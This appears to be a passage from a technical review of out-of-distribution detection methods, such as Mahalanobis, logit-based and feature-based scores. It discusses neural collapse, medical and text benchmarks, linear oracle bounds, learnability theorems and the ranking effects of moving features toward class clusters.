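Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier explain the rankings by the degree of neural collapse. With Tiny ImageNet, the VGG-13's features varied little within classes, and the class means were closely aligned with the weight vectors. In such a network, the cosine between a feature and a weight vector indicates how close the feature is to a cluster, and CTM and NNGuide did well. With CIFAR-100, the means and weight vectors were less aligned, and fDBD, which uses distance to the decision boundaries, joined the top group. The transformer was further from collapse on every dataset. Its class means summarized how it classified less well, so scores that don't rely on them had an advantage.

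This fits the theory, but two networks cannot establish it. They differ in architecture, pretraining and whether training started from scratch, and any of these, rather than collapse, could have changed the ranking. Zhang and colleagues show how much pretraining can matter. They trained a linear classifier on DINOv2 features, and it beat an ordinary supervised classifier with the same transformer design at OOD detection in every setting.

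The projection experiments come somewhat closer to testing the explanation, because they change the features a score uses while keeping the network fixed. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier kept only the main directions of the training features, NNGuide and a version of CTM performed better on the VGG-13. On the transformer, keeping the main directions of the predicted class reduced the spread within classes and improved GradNorm and kernel PCA. But the first projection barely changed the overall measures of collapse, so those measures do not capture everything that helped.

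### Medical images

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues tested 24 post-hoc detectors on medical images in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025). One of their benchmarks uses microscope images of tumors. The known images come from one group of slides. The near sets come from seven other groups, and the far sets from different kinds of slide altogether. A further pair of sets shows the known kind of tissue under different imaging conditions. The table gives average AUROCs, with these altered images treated as inputs to flag:

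| Score | Known tissue, altered imaging | Near sets | Far sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 99.2% | 91.8% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 58.6% | 63.2% | 90.9% |
| Nearest neighbors | 58.0% | 61.6% | 90.2% |
| Softmax after temperature scaling | 53.6% | 56.1% | 81.4% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 49.5% | 52.2% | 60.7% |

The multi-layer Mahalanobis score, one of the worst detectors on CIFAR-10, is far ahead of the others here, possibly because it detects differences in imaging conditions. Its AUROC was 99% or more on the five near sets with imaging conditions visibly different from the known group's, but only 71.5% and 73.8% on the other two. These two appear to be the groups that, according to the supplement to *OpenMIBOOD*, share the known group's imaging hardware, institute and staining protocol.

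The detector therefore seems to respond mainly to how a slide was prepared and photographed. Early layers are well suited to this because they respond to color and contrast. The detector also flags known tissue from other equipment almost perfectly. That can be useful to a hospital that wants to know when a scanner differs from the one used in training, but a high average score does not mean that the detector would detect a new kind of tumor on the old scanner.

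The relative score probably does poorly here because medical classifiers often have only a few classes. As shown earlier, the score depends on at most C − 1 directions of the feature space for C classes, so with three classes it uses at most two. It discards the directions in which the effects of a different scanner or stain are most likely to appear.

According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's summary of the benchmark's wider findings, feature-based scores outperform probability-based ones in most medical settings. ViM, which did well on ImageNet, was inconsistent. Feature-based detectors can use the narrow range of images that one laboratory produces, rather than tight clusters for many classes. Di Salvo and colleagues got a gain from the Mahalanobis distance without any class labels, which is consistent with this.

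### Text with and without classes

Text classifiers still have class clusters, and fine-tuning can make them tight. In 2021, Podolskiy and colleagues compared methods for detecting unfamiliar requests to dialogue systems, and the Mahalanobis distance in the features of a fine-tuned transformer worked best on all three of their datasets. They attributed this to fine-tuning, which makes the features of known requests more uniform and leaves unfamiliar ones with a different geometry. Ren and colleagues' CLINC results, described earlier, fit this explanation, since the original Mahalanobis score did far better after fine-tuning than before.

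A model that writes summaries or translations has no such classes. In 2023, Ren and colleagues adapted the relative Mahalanobis score to this case by treating the whole training domain as one cluster. They averaged the model's internal vectors over the words of a text to get a single feature z, and fitted one Gaussian to the features of the training texts. The score compares the distance from this Gaussian with the distance from a second one:

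R(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) − (z − μ_0)ᵀ Σ_0⁻¹ (z − μ_0)

For a classifier, the background Gaussian was fitted to the same training data without labels. Here there is only a single cluster, so doing that would make both Gaussians identical and R(z) zero for every text. The background Gaussian was therefore fitted to other data, a broad collection of text.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect of the subtraction. Suppose all the means are zero and the training texts have a standard deviation of 1 in both directions, while the background texts have a standard deviation of 5 in the first and 1 in the second. The feature (3, 0) scores 9 − 0.36 = 8.64, and (0, 3) scores 9 − 9 = 0. Both are equally far from the training texts, but (3, 0) scores higher because the training texts vary much less than text in general in the first direction.

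The choice of background therefore plays part of the role that class labels play in a classifier, because it determines which differences between texts count as a change of domain and which count as ordinary variation. A background too similar to the training domain would cancel most of the signal, and one that lacks some kind of ordinary variation would leave that variation in the score.

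## What clustering does not guarantee

Detectors that rely on clusters work only if ID inputs have features close to their class means, OOD inputs have features somewhere else, and the chosen score reflects the difference. Ordinary training directly shapes only the features of known classes.

### Two networks that agree on every ID input

A toy example shows how much ID data leave open. Suppose inputs are single numbers. One class covers the interval from 0 to 1 evenly and another the interval from 3 to 4, while unfamiliar inputs cover the interval from 6 to 7. Network A uses the input itself as its feature, so z = x. Network B has one additional ReLU unit:

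z = x − 1.2 max(0, x − 4)

The additional unit outputs zero for every ID input. With the same last layer, the two networks therefore have identical features, logits and losses on all ID inputs, including held-out ones, and no measurement on ID data can tell them apart. Yet a detector that uses the distance to the nearest class mean is perfect on one network and fails on the other:

| | Network A | Network B |
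|---|---|---|
| Features of unfamiliar inputs | 6 to 7 | 3.4 to 3.6 |
| Their distance to the nearest class mean | 2.5 to 3.5 | 0 to 0.1 |
| AUROC | 100% | 10% |
| FPR95 | 0% | 100% |

ID inputs lie up to 0.5 from their class mean, so in Network B the unfamiliar inputs look more typical than most ID inputs.

The same construction works for images if there is a gap between the ID images and the unfamiliar ones. Let h(x) be a continuous function that equals 0 on the ID images and 1 on the unfamiliar ones. Replacing the feature z(x) with

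z(x) + h(x)(μ_c − z(x))

leaves every ID feature unchanged and moves every unfamiliar one onto the mean of class c. Full neural collapse does not exclude this, because it constrains only the features of training examples.

Where a real network puts unfamiliar images depends on its architecture, its random starting weights, weight decay and any pretraining. Weight decay would favor Network A here, because Network B needs extra weights. These factors often keep unfamiliar images away from the clusters, but the evidence comes from particular networks and test sets.

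### Dogs among the cats

Li and colleagues argue that detectors often fail for this reason in practice. The conference version of their work, *Position* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), is a position paper arguing that classifiers trained only on ID classes are the wrong tool for OOD detection. A feature-based score measures how unusual the features are, and a logit-based score measures the classifier's uncertainty about the label, but neither is the probability that the input came from another distribution.

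In their simplest demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they used dogs as the OOD class, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. In a plot of the two main directions of the features, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats. This is unsurprising, since training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

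Li and colleagues then looked for the same problem in four networks trained on ImageNet, two ResNets and two vision transformers. For each network and OOD set, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from both ID and OOD features. A real detector has no OOD examples to learn from, but even with them the oracle could not clearly separate held-out ID and OOD features on difficult sets such as ImageNet-OOD, which Yang and colleagues designed to differ from ImageNet only in its classes. Li and colleagues call the oracle's shortfall from an AUROC of 100% irreducible error, meaning that no feature-based detector could avoid it.

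### What a linear oracle bounds

That conclusion is too strong, because other methods can make better use of the features than a linear classifier. Suppose the features are points on a line, with two ID classes at −4 and 4 and all unfamiliar inputs at 0. Any linear score either rises or falls along the line, so it ranks one ID class above the unfamiliar inputs and the other below them. If the classes are equally common, its AUROC is 50%. The distance to the nearest class mean separates ID inputs from unfamiliar ones perfectly.

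The oracle's AUROC is therefore a lower bound on how much information the features contain about the difference. Li and colleagues describe it as a proxy for the best possible performance. It may be a good one, since a linear classifier has far more freedom in hundreds of dimensions than in one.

The actual limit depends on how much the ID and OOD feature distributions overlap. Let t be their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of features. At any threshold, the share of ID inputs that a detector accepts can exceed the share of OOD inputs it accepts by at most t. It follows that

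AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − t)²/2

With t = 0.5, for example, no score computed from the features can have an AUROC above 87.5%. However, t is hard to estimate in high dimensions, and the oracle gives only a lower bound. If the oracle's AUROC is 95%, t is at least 0.68, but it could still be 1, in which case a perfect detector exists.

The dog experiment has a similar gap. It shows that the Mahalanobis score failed, but a two-dimensional plot can't rule out a difference in other directions.

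### Directions that suit one OOD set

Even when the features contain the necessary information, a distance may obscure it by including directions that carry none. To measure this effect, Li and colleagues computed principal components from ID and OOD features together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC on each OOD set. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. On the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the linear oracle.

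An engineer could not use this procedure, because it requires the OOD features in advance. Components chosen for one OOD set also did not carry over to others. On the smaller vision transformer, ViT-S/16, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but made it much worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

The earlier two-dimensional example for the Mahalanobis score, with class means at (4, 0) and (−4, 0), has the same conflict. The feature (4, 2) is unusual only in its second coordinate and (20, 0) only in its first, so a detector that keeps one coordinate misses one of the two points. Keeping every direction avoids this problem, but in high dimensions the uninformative directions add noise, as they did in the simulation by Ren and colleagues.

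The relative Mahalanobis score and ViM are both meant to find useful directions from ID data alone. On the transformers, with ImageNet-OOD as the test set, they gave little or no improvement over the plain Mahalanobis score and performed much worse than the version with components chosen from OOD data.

The best way to weight the directions also varies. Li and colleagues took the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score for an ImageNet ResNet-50 and gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into a Euclidean one. The model fitted the ID features progressively worse, but the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. Kamoi and Kobayashi, however, had found that dividing by the variance helped with CIFAR-10 and house numbers. The networks also differed, but nobody could have determined which distance to use from the ID data in either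 case.

### Logits, hybrids and other remedies

Logit-based scores cannot separate ID from OOD inputs when their features coincide, and they also perform poorly on ambiguous ID images. Li and colleagues selected ImageNet images that human annotators had given several labels, and found that logit-based scores distinguished them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

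They also tested a language model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. At the usual threshold, it accepted about 95% of sentence pairs from a dataset based on image captions. This is weaker evidence, because the captions dataset uses the same three labels as the training data, so a good classifier should arguably accept such pairs.

Hybrid detectors combine features and logits because each might reveal outliers that the other misses. To test this, Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis score to softmax confidence after putting both on the same scale. The sum beat both scores on Textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, another hybrid detector, did not consistently beat the two individual scores either.

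Other common remedies had limits of their own:

- Outlier exposure improved detection on most sets of new classes, but not on handwritten digits. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on known classes with a changed appearance.
- An extra "unfamiliar" class helped only with inputs similar to its training examples. A network that had seen cups and skyscrapers as examples of this class recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. Its known classes were keyboards and porcupines.
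- Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about the network's weights. This uncertainty shrinks as the ID data grow, although unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar. In a small experiment with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew.

### Scale and strong pretrained models

Li and colleagues also compared twelve networks of increasing size, up to the largest DINOv2 model. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's error fell slowly with size and was still above 5% for the largest network. The best of six ordinary detectors performed clearly worse than the oracle at every size. They conclude that scale alone does not solve the problem.

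Scale did help considerably, however. In their figures, the FPR95 of the largest logit on ImageNet-OOD fell from 80.4% with a ResNet-50 to 44.8% with the largest DINOv2 model. Some of the oracle's remaining error could also come from test images that show known classes, though Yang and colleagues took care to exclude them.

Pretraining can also greatly improve performance with the Mahalanobis score itself. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, its AUROC was 75% on the Wide ResNet of Ren and colleagues and 98% on Fort's pretrained vision transformer. Fort cites a human benchmark of about 96%. These results show that feature-based detection can work well on near-OOD inputs.

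Good detection results from a pretrained network do not show that it can recognize something it has never seen. The pretraining data can include images of the supposedly unfamiliar classes, which are then new only to the last stage of training. Li and colleagues found a clear case among 54 networks they compared. Those pretrained on ImageNet-21k did much better on ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from ImageNet-21k, than others with almost the same accuracy. Broad pretraining can still help, and Li and colleagues recommend it, but the benefit may not extend to objects missing from the pretraining data.

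These figures also hold only if nobody is trying to fool the detector. Fort showed that small deliberate changes to an input can defeat all these scores, even on strong pretrained networks.

### A failure caused by the test set

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, identifies a different source of poor results and describes the finding as complementary to the critique by Li and colleagues. A detector for scanned documents initially had an AUROC of only 32.6%. Memos were supposed to be the unfamiliar class, but the network had trained on them and the detector's ID reference data included them, so classifying them as familiar was correct. When Balachandran retrained the network without memos, the detector's AUROC rose to 91.1%, and the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score on the same test rose from 55.5% to 93.7%.

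A very poor result can come from a faulty test rather than the features. Balachandran suggests that the test may be faulty if a linear classifier with access to OOD labels separates the groups almost perfectly while every detector fitted to ID data does badly. Training on a supposedly OOD class makes it easy to separate from the others, and including it in the reference data makes it score as normal.

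The gap between an oracle and a detector remained after the fault was removed. Balachandran measured how a network's features changed when parts of the network were switched off. In 19 settings without the fault, the oracle, a linear classifier given OOD labels, used these measurements to separate ID from OOD inputs with AUROCs of 87% to 100%. No detector fitted to ID data alone matched it. The result supports the claim that ID data do not reveal which differences matter, and gives less support to the claim that the differences are absent.

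### When detection is learnable

Several theorems make these limits precise. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines learnability for a family of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions. Detection is learnable for the family if some algorithm, trained only on ID examples, approaches the lowest achievable error for every pair as the number of examples grows, with the same guaranteed rate for all pairs.

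If the family contains all pairs, detection is not learnable. One obstacle is overlap between ID and OOD inputs. Suppose 20% of ID inputs and 20% of OOD inputs fall in the same region with the same distribution, and the rest are easy to separate. If a share α of all test inputs is OOD, accepting inputs in that region as ID adds 0.2α to the error rate, and rejecting them adds 0.2(1 − α). The better choice depends on α, which cannot be determined from the training data.

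Detection is not guaranteed to be learnable even when the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data don't overlap. For detectors based on fully connected networks, including those that threshold softmax confidence or the energy score, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable over all non-overlapping pairs of distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a CIFAR image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are about 10^7398 possible images, far too many for the guarantee to be useful.

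In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the results from a single threshold to AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds, and again concluded that no one detector should be expected to work everywhere.

Detection becomes possible if a gap separates ID from OOD inputs. Fang and colleagues call a task far OOD if the regions the two distributions occupy are more than some fixed distance τ apart. If the input space is also closed and bounded, a nearest-neighbor detector approaches the lowest possible error. They suspect that the distributions overlap in some near OOD tasks, where detection may not be learnable, but they leave the theory of near OOD open.

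*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition so that the number of examples needed can depend on the ID distribution. Even under this definition, detection over all non-overlapping pairs remains impossible without a gap. With a known gap of τ, the paper's general procedure reduces to accepting an input if it is within τ of some training example. This rule never accepts an OOD input, and it rejects fewer ID inputs as the training set grows.

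The rule can need a very large number of examples. If ID inputs fill a cube with sides of length 10τ, covering it takes at least 32 examples in two dimensions and about 3.9 billion in ten. The rule is practical only if ID inputs occupy a small or low-dimensional region, as they would if they formed tight clusters.

But the theorem assumes a gap between in-distribution and OOD data, which is a stronger form of the assumption that OOD features lie elsewhere. The gap must also exist in the space where the detector measures distance, and feature collapse can close it there even when the images themselves are separated.

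### Density depends on the coordinates

Many detectors treat low density under the ID distribution as a sign that an input is OOD. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this can fail even if the density estimate is exact. If an invertible function f gives the same data new coordinates, the density at each point becomes

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|

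where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of f. Density falls where f stretches the space and rises where f compresses it.

Take ID inputs between 0 and 1 with density 2x. Replacing x with x² or x⁴ loses no information, because either can be converted back. But it changes the densities completely:

| Input x | Density of x | Density of x² | Density of x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
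| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

In the original coordinates, 0.1 is the least typical of the three inputs. Squaring the inputs makes all three equally typical, and raising them to the fourth power makes 0.1 the most typical. Le Lan and Dinh show that a broad class of distributions, in any number of dimensions, can be mapped to a constant density.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that with unlimited data, whether an object is an anomaly should not depend on the coordinates used to describe it. One can reply that a network's features are not arbitrary coordinates, because training shapes them to bring similar pictures together. Le Lan and Dinh would agree that anomaly detection needs prior knowledge, and they ask researchers to state it explicitly. For a feature-based detector, that knowledge is the assumption that unfamiliar inputs have features in regions where ID features are rare.

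Linear changes of coordinates are harmless because they multiply every density by the same number, and they leave the Mahalanobis distance unchanged if one recomputes the means and covariance. Nonlinear changes, such as those between one network's features and another's, cause the problem.

### What a Gaussian guarantee covers

Morteza and Li prove that thresholding their GEM score gives exactly the same decisions as thresholding the true ID density, assuming the earlier Gaussian model with equally common classes. They call the detector that uses the true density "ideal". A weighted version of GEM covers classes of unequal size.

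"Ideal" here refers only to the ID distribution. If both distributions are known, the best score is the ratio p_in(x)/p_out(x), by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. This ratio ranks inputs in the same order as the ID density if the OOD density is constant across them. Unlike the density, the ratio does not depend on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities at a given point by the same number.

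In an example from Li and colleagues, ID inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD inputs a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The exact ID density ranks inputs by how close they are to 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Ranking smaller numbers as more ID gives 92.1%, the best possible. The density score treats an input of −2 as suspicious, although it is far more likely to be ID than OOD. The second score would fail if the OOD mean were −2, and one cannot tell from ID data which case applies.

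### Moving features toward the clusters

Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether it helps to move each new feature toward the nearest cluster before scoring it. If ID features belong in the clusters, they should move into one more easily than OOD features do.

One method scales features to length 1 and uses stored training features to create a landscape with a well for each class. A new feature starts at rest and rolls downhill. Its score is its highest affinity to any class at any point on the path, including the start, so moving can only raise the score or leave it unchanged.

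However, AUROC depends on how ID and OOD inputs rank against one another. Call an ID–OOD pair corrected if the movement puts it in the right order, and spoiled if it puts a previously correct pair in the wrong order. If there are no ties, then

change in AUROC = Pr(corrected) − Pr(spoiled)

All other pairs keep their order and cancel out. In the following made-up example, every score rises:

| | Scores before | Scores after |
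|---|---|---|
| ID inputs | 9, 6, 4 | 20, 6.5, 6 |
| OOD inputs | 5, 3 | 5.5, 7 |

The ID input that starts at 4 overtakes the OOD input that starts at 5, which corrects one pair. The OOD input that starts at 3 overtakes two ID inputs, which puts two pairs in the wrong order. The AUROC falls from 5/6 to 4/6, although ID scores rise by 4.5 on average and OOD scores by only 2.25. The rise from 9 to 20 does not improve the AUROC because that input already ranked first.

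For small changes, only pairs with nearly equal scores can switch. Let the new score be s(x) + ηr(x), where η is small. Under some regularity conditions, Wang and Xiao prove that the AUROC changes at η = 0 at the rate

p(0) · E[r(X_in) − r(X_out) | s(X_in) = s(X_out)]

where p(0) is the density of the difference between ID and OOD scores at zero. In a separate experiment, they averaged the relative change over the 5% of pairs with the closest scores. The sign of this average matched the direction of the AUROC change in 14 of 15 runs, though many of the changes were tiny.

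In their main test, Wang and Xiao let each feature move toward the class with the strongest current pull. They chose the number of steps on one part of the ImageNet validation data, checked it on another and then applied it unchanged to other datasets. The table gives AUROCs:

| Dataset | Without movement | With movement |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out part | 71.79% | 72.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.42% | 87.98% |
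| CIFAR-100 | 84.26% | 83.84% |
| ImageNet-200 | 88.09% | 87.53% |

Performance fell in all nine runs on the other datasets. None of the 20,205 tracked features switched to a different class during the movement, so the drop did not come from features moving to the wrong cluster. The losses are small, but they show that a gain from attraction on one dataset may not carry over to another.

Wang and Xiao also prove that refining a score lowers the AUROC for some distributions unless the refinement preserves every strict ordering in the original score. Suppose the original score ranks x above y and the refined score does not. If every ID input is x and every OOD input is y, the original AUROC is 100%, while the refined one is 50% if the scores tie and 0% if the order reverses. A refinement that never lowers the AUROC therefore leaves it unchanged whenever the original score has no ties.

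The argument covers any fixed change to a score, including feature normalization, background subtraction and activation shaping. Such changes may still be useful, because real inputs are not limited to two points and an engineer works with a particular ID distribution, whereas the proof allows any. If OOD inputs never fall in the region that ID inputs occupy, a change that ranks everything inside that region above everything outside it can help and never does harm, whatever the OOD distribution. But the engineer would have to know where the region ends to build such a change.
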